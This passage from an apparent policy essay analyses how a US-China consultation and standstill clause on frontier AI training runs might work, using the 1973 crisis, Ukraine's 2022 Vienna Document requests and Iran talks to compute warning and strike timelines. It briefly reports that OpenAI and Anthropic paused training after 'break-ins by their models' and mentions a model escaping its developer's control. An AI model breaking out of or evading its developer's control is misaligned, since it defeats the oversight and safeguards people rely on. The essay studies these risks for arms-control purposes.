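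The drafters would also have to decide how easily a state could invoke the clause. One state can start the Vienna procedure alone. The Berlin mechanism, a companion OSCE procedure for political emergencies, requires twelve other states to support a request before a meeting is held. In *Coping with Uncertainty*, a study of both procedures, Dunay (2001) thinks great powers would seldom have to face such a meeting, because the other states' support depends on politics. An agreement between two countries would have no third party to support a request unless the two appointed a neutral panel.

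### The crisis of October 1973

The 1973 agreement was less than four months old when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. By 24 October the UN Security Council had called for a ceasefire, but Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army near the Suez Canal. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, believed Israel was still attacking and proposed to President Richard Nixon that their countries send troops together to enforce the ceasefire. He added that the Soviet Union might otherwise have to act alone.

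According to *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, Brezhnev's letter arrived at about 10 p.m. The United States raised the alert level of its forces, including nuclear units, at 11:41 p.m., about six hours before its reply reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m. Nixon, preoccupied with the Watergate scandal, saw neither the letter nor the reply that night.

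The United States issued the alert in response to a threat that Soviet leaders did not mean to carry out. Burr reports that nobody in the Politburo intended to send troops, and that Brezhnev had added the sentence about acting alone to pressure Washington. When he heard of the alert, he asked his colleagues why the Americans thought he was threatening them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*. American officials had also misread a pause in Soviet supply flights to Egypt as a sign that troops were about to move.

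The US could have asked Moscow, which might have cleared this up. Brezhnev and Nixon had used the hotline the day before, and the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, was in regular contact with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. But Kissinger didn't want to ask. The official American edition of *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) quotes Kissinger's memoirs, in which he says he wanted a refusal that would shock the Soviets into giving up the idea. A government with that aim has no reason to consult the other side until the shock has worked.

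The duty to consult did come up the next day. In Dobrynin's *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (1973), the ambassador advised Moscow to counter the American account of events by asking for an explanation of the alert under the consultation article and announcing publicly that it had asked. A government could use a consultation clause on AI in the same way, to win an argument about who was to blame.

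The two sides also disagreed about the facts. According to Burr, the Americans thought the front was quiet, while Brezhnev thought Israel was still advancing, perhaps because information was reaching him slowly. There were too few UN observers to settle the matter. Governments consulting about a training run could also be unable to settle the facts unless they had agreed beforehand whose readings to trust.

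The crisis still passed quickly. Brezhnev's next letter was mild, and the Security Council created a force to supervise the ceasefire. Kissinger had told his staff on 23 October that the war could easily have escalated without the close relationship with Moscow. Regular contact may have helped more than the written duty to consult, which Kissinger later said had achieved little.

### Ukraine's requests before the 2022 invasion

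The Vienna Document has the deadlines that the 1973 agreement lacks. A worried state sends a request giving the cause of its concern and, if possible, the type and location of the activity, according to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016). Every member state receives the request and the reply. Dunay explains that the designers expected conflicts to arise from uncertainty, so they relied on international attention and provided no sanctions. He concluded in 2001 that the procedure could not work against leaders who had already planned to break the rules.

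Ukraine used the procedure in 2014, when Russia was massing troops near its border, and got no detailed answer, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine triggers risk reduction measure through OSCE*. Ukraine invoked the document again in April 2021, according to Davis's *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*. Russia reportedly stayed away from the meeting, but it let Swiss inspectors visit two border regions in May and withdrew some of its forces. In January 2022, Davis adds, Russia refused an inspection requested by Latvia, reportedly citing Covid-19.

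Ukraine made its last request on 11 February 2022. Russia missed the 48-hour deadline and skipped both meetings that followed. It called the request groundless, saying it was carrying out no unusual military activity, according to TASS's *Ukraine's request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless*. The record of the second meeting, the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), includes Ukraine's estimate that up to 150,000 Russian troops were close to its border or in Crimea, and Canada's complaint that Russia's response had made no attempt to address Ukraine's concerns. Russia invaded on 24 February, 13 days after the request.

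Davis concludes that the Vienna Document drew attention to the build-up but could not reverse it or prevent the attack. Some of the activity may have been falsely reassuring. On 14 February, Belarus and Ukraine agreed to let each other observe their military exercises. Ten days later, Russian forces that had gathered in Belarus for a joint exercise took part in the invasion.

The comparison with AI has an important limit because in a dispute over a training run, the state that asks for an explanation is the one that might attack. In 2022, Russia was preparing to attack Ukraine when Ukraine asked for the explanation Russia was obliged to give. The state doing the training resembles Russia only if it intends to finish the run regardless of its promises, in which case it could ignore questions as Russia did.

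A deadline could still help the worried government. If the builder gave no answer within 48 hours, the government would know to expect little cooperation while 43 days of a 45-day consultation remained. But it would be reckless for the clause to release the government from its promise not to strike as soon as the builder missed a deadline, because innocent governments miss deadlines too. Dunay reports that when Belarus asked seven countries about NATO's operation in Kosovo in 1999, Britain, Italy and Macedonia replied late and Bosnia did not reply.

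### Talks and the strikes on Iran

American talks with Iran show that negotiation may not delay force for long when nobody has promised to hold back in the meantime. The talks began in April 2025, with President Trump threatening military action if they failed, according to The Jakarta Post's *US-Iran nuclear talks in Oman cancelled* (2025). Argus Media's *Iran suggests upcoming nuclear talks with US are off* (2025) reports that Oman, the mediator, confirmed on 12 June that a sixth round would take place on 15 June. Israel attacked Iran early on 13 June. PBS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks won't take place after Israel's surprise attack on Tehran* reports that Oman then called off the round. American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days after the first Israeli strikes.

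The 2025 attack came during talks, from a state that was not a party to them. A consultation clause between the United States and China would likewise not bind a third country that feared the same training run. Announcing the date of the next meeting could even help an attacker if the target relaxed its guard until then.

In June 2026, talks stopped some strikes. American forces had just hit several Iranian military sites, and Trump said one morning that the attacks would continue and might escalate. PBS's *Trump calls off threatened strikes, says deal with Iran is close* reports that he cancelled that evening's strikes a few hours later, citing progress in the talks. DW (2026) reports that he kept a naval blockade in place until the two sides completed the deal.

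The June 2026 strikes and talks overlapped, so the talks had not prevented the strikes. If Trump's explanation is right, he held back because he expected to get what he wanted. An AI builder might similarly gain time by offering something valuable, such as an inspection. But neither episode shows whether a government would keep a promise to wait, because nobody had made one.

### Adding up the days

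The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the builder gives notice 30 days before a 90-day training run, so the worried government has 120 days until the run ends. If inspectors take 20 days, consultation takes 45, and the armed forces need 15 to prepare a strike, the government needs 80 days in total and has 40 to spare.

In general, the spare time is the length of the notice plus the length of the run, minus the time needed for the inspection, the consultation and the preparation of a strike.

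| Case | Days until the run ends | Days for inspection and consultation | Days to prepare a strike | Days to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day run, 30 days' notice | 120 | 65 | 15 | 40 |
| 90-day run found on day 50, no talks | 40 | 0 | 15 | 25 |
| 90-day run found on day 50, with talks | 40 | 65 | 15 | −40 |
| 30-day run, 30 days' notice | 60 | 65 | 15 | −20 |

If the builder gives no notice and a rival discovers the run on day 50, the rival has 40 days left. Preparing a strike takes 15 of them, which leaves 25 for consultation, but the full procedure takes 65. A government that kept its promise to consult would lose the option of striking, so it would be tempted to skip the talks.

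A 30-day run causes the same problem even with full notice. The government has 60 days before the run ends, but the consultation ends five days after that. To keep the option of a strike open, the two sides would have to limit their talks to 25 days, or the developer would have to give at least 50 days' notice. For a 10-day run, they would have to limit the talks to five days, or the developer would have to give at least 70 days' notice. Developers might then have to announce runs before they had decided on them.

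The worried government could save 15 days by preparing its strike during the talks. But the builder might notice the preparations and conclude that the talks were a cover for an attack. It might then hurry to finish the run or strike first.

A standstill is a better answer because the run would not start until the consultation ended. In the 30-day case, the builder would have planned to start on day 30. If it waited until the consultation ended on day 65, the run would end on day 95. The worried government would then still have 30 days after the consultation in which to act, or 15 days once it had prepared a strike.

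The builder should halt the undeclared run as soon as the complaint is made. If it stopped on day 50, all 40 days would remain when the talks ended. If it kept working until the inspectors had finished, 20 days would remain, and preparing a strike would leave only five.

A standstill also shifts the benefit of delay from the builder to the accuser. The builder can no longer continue its training run while the parties argue about procedure, so it has good reason to produce its evidence quickly. The accuser, however, has little to lose by being hard to satisfy.

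### Who would accept a standstill

On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke against stopping AI work, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank Center for American Progress, quotes the remark and calls for the two countries to discuss slowing the most advanced AI development. The report suggests that Chinese cooperation might change Bessent's mind, but acknowledges that it might not.

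His objection is strongest when only one side halts. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A 45-day standstill would use up roughly a quarter of that lead. The clause could require the accuser to stop its own largest run for the same period, although this would barely constrain a state that had nothing important running.

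AI companies have shown that they can pause training. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models in July 2026 after the break-ins by their models. They largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies also signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development, and both companies endorsed it. However, the companies chose when to stop and resume, whereas a rival government would choose the date of a standstill.

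Governments would also need the power to order a halt. The United States has used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, according to the same report. A halt to releasing models is easier to verify than a halt to training them, and the US government might need new legal powers to promise a halt to training.

A builder would gain from a standstill if the delay did less harm than the risk of attack it removed. If the delay does 5 units of harm and a strike would do 100, the standstill is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a strike by more than five percentage points. Leaders who believe a strike could never happen would see no reason to accept any delay. They might change their minds in a crisis, but there would then be little time to negotiate the terms. The best chance of agreement is probably before a crisis, on a standstill that both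 sides expect to use rarely.

### False alarms

A clause that stops a rival's work gives governments a reason to complain even when they aren't afraid. Three unfounded complaints in a year, each causing a 45-day halt, would stop a developer's work for 135 days. States seldom used the Vienna and Berlin procedures in the 1990s, but a request caused its target only some embarrassment. Still, Russia used the Berlin mechanism in 1999 to protest against NATO's war over Kosovo and, Dunay suggests, was satisfied to have made its point in public. Governments would be much more tempted to make unfounded complaints if a complaint could idle 100,000 chips.

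The Center for American Progress proposes that the two countries define a "genuine security threat" from advanced AI that would require them to slow development. Chinese state television had called for a distinction between such threats and mere technological competition. A shared definition could decide which complaints trigger consultation. It would work well for a model that escapes its developer's control. It would be harder to apply to a training run expected to give its builder a large lead, because the builder would reject its rival's claim of a threat and call the run competition.

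The clause could instead provide for a short automatic halt of perhaps five days, which a neutral panel could extend if it found a discrepancy between the builder's declaration and the evidence. Five days would be a minor delay for the builder. But if inspectors need 20 days to find a discrepancy, the run would resume before they had anything to show the panel, so a short halt would work only with much faster inspections.

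### How faster progress shrinks the window

Governments negotiate at much the same speed as they did in 1973, while AI is advancing faster. METR measures the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are mostly software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

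At that rate, the time horizon would grow by about a third during a 45-day consultation and would more than double over the 120 days in the first case. Officials could begin talks about a model that seemed far ahead of its rivals and finish after others had caught up. The builder's forecast of the model's abilities could also be out of date before the inspectors reported. However, a longer time horizon does not by itself make training runs shorter.

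Better algorithms can shorten a training run enough that the talks outlast it. Scher and colleagues cite a two-thirds yearly fall in the computation needed for the same result. At that rate, a run that takes 90 days now would take 30 days on the same chips a year from now, and the case with 40 days to spare would become one in which the run ends before the talks do. Developers often use such savings to train stronger models instead, so their runs may stay long. But the time needed to reach a particular ability that a rival fears, such as automating AI research, would still shrink.

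Automated research could speed this up further. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Scher and colleagues think automated research could then produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

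Suppose automation shortens the 90-day run while inspection, talks and strike preparation still take 80 days. With 30 days' notice, the government has no spare time once the run goes 1.8 times as fast, because the notice period and the 50-day run then total 80 days. If the run goes ten times as fast, it takes nine days, and the government has 39 days for 80 days of work. AI might help inspectors analyse their evidence more quickly, but leaders would still need time to consult their allies and decide. In 1973 NATO members complained that they had heard of the American alert more than seven hours late.

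The group sharply shortened its forecasts in November, which shows how uncertain such dates are. Still, the two superpowers spent more than a year negotiating the 1973 agreement. If talks on an AI clause began now and took as long, they would finish around the end of 2027 or later, when the researchers the AI Futures Project expects might already be at work. Negotiators could prepare for this by setting deadlines as fractions of the remaining run, such as a quarter of it for the talks. The deadlines would then tighten automatically as runs got shorter.

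### When no single run marks the danger

These calculations assume that everyone knows which run matters and when it will end. If a dangerous ability emerged gradually from many small experiments, there would be no end date to count back from, and the worried government could not tell whether 45 days of talks would leave it enough time to act.

A developer could also avoid the clause by splitting a run into several smaller jobs. Davis reports that NATO members accused Russia of similarly splitting large exercises into parts of fewer than 13,000 troops, the level at which the Vienna Document requires observers. If the disputed work were a company's entire research programme, a standstill would have to stop all of it, which would cost far more than postponing one run.

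Gradual progress might also make a strike less tempting, because no particular day would be the last chance to act. Emergency consultation would then matter less than regular meetings. The two governments could meet every three months to compare test results and the share of AI research that systems do without people. They could also agree in advance which results would require a halt. The builder might refuse to reveal that much about its ordinary work.

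### What the builder could do with the time

A government that objects to an AI project may fear that the builder will use the consultation to put the project out of reach. A connection that carries ten gigabits a second can copy a two-terabyte file of model weights in less than half an hour. The builder could copy an unfinished model to another site on the first day of the talks, or before the complaint arrived, so a long consultation adds little to this risk.

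During a 45-day consultation period, the builder could move some of its chips elsewhere, install air defences and close weaknesses in its networks, all of which would make a later strike less likely to succeed. A government that foresaw this might prefer to strike at once.

In the earlier example with invented losses, the choice depends on how likely a strike is to work after the talks. With only an ambiguous sign, the government expected to lose 45 by striking immediately. Suppose consultation is equally likely to lower the chance of a real bid to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, and the government strikes only in the second case. If a strike after the talks still works half the time, talking first gives an expected loss of 37.5, so the government should talk. If the delay has cut the chance of success to a quarter, the expected loss is 48.75, so the government should strike at once. The two options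 have equal expected losses when a strike after the talks has a one in three chance of success.

A standstill meant to prevent an early strike would have to cover more than computation. The builder would have to leave its chips where they were, keep the interim weights on the site and postpone new defences. Cameras could show whether chips had left, but monitors would have to watch every connection out of the building to detect a copied file, and they could not undo a copy already made. By agreeing to this, the builder would stay vulnerable while its rival decided whether to attack. Supporters of MAIM would see that as a strength, but the builder's generals would probably object.

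These terms would only preserve the rival's chance to act later. If the talks confirmed that the run would leave the builder dominant, the commitment problem would remain, and the rival might strike when the standstill ended.

### What would settle the question

Governments could collect some of the missing facts now. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how long various actors would need to build a data centre or reach a particular level of AI ability. Developers could tell their own governments how long their largest runs last, how often the planned dates change, and how much time they lose by stopping and restarting one. With 30 days' notice and the durations used here, a consultation without a standstill fails for any run shorter than 50 days. If most of the runs that worry rivals are shorter than that, negotiators would need a standstill, much faster procedures or longer notice.

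Two allied governments could then time the procedure in 20 mock disputes, some about harmless runs and some about runs that break an agreed limit. They would record how long each step took and whether the inspectors reached the right answer. The United States and China could later try a practice standstill. Each would stop one commercial run for 48 hours while the other checked that no training continued and no chips left the site. They would learn what a halt costs and whether monitors can detect an attempt to copy the weights.

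War games could test whether a standstill clause makes an early strike less likely. Half the teams would play with the clause and half without it, and the organisers would compare how many teams attacked and on which day. If the teams with the clause attacked less often but earlier, the clause would have a serious flaw, because fear of losing the chance to strike would be driving some teams to attack sooner. Players risk nothing themselves, so the difference between the two groups would be more useful than the number of strikes in either.

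Real disputes would provide better evidence, especially if a government answered within 48 hours during a quarrel about something else, or stopped a valuable training run because a rival had asked. But even a long record of peaceful consultations could be misleading, because a government that has decided on a surprise attack has no reason to announce its concern first. The disputes that reach consultation would therefore mostly involve governments still willing to wait.
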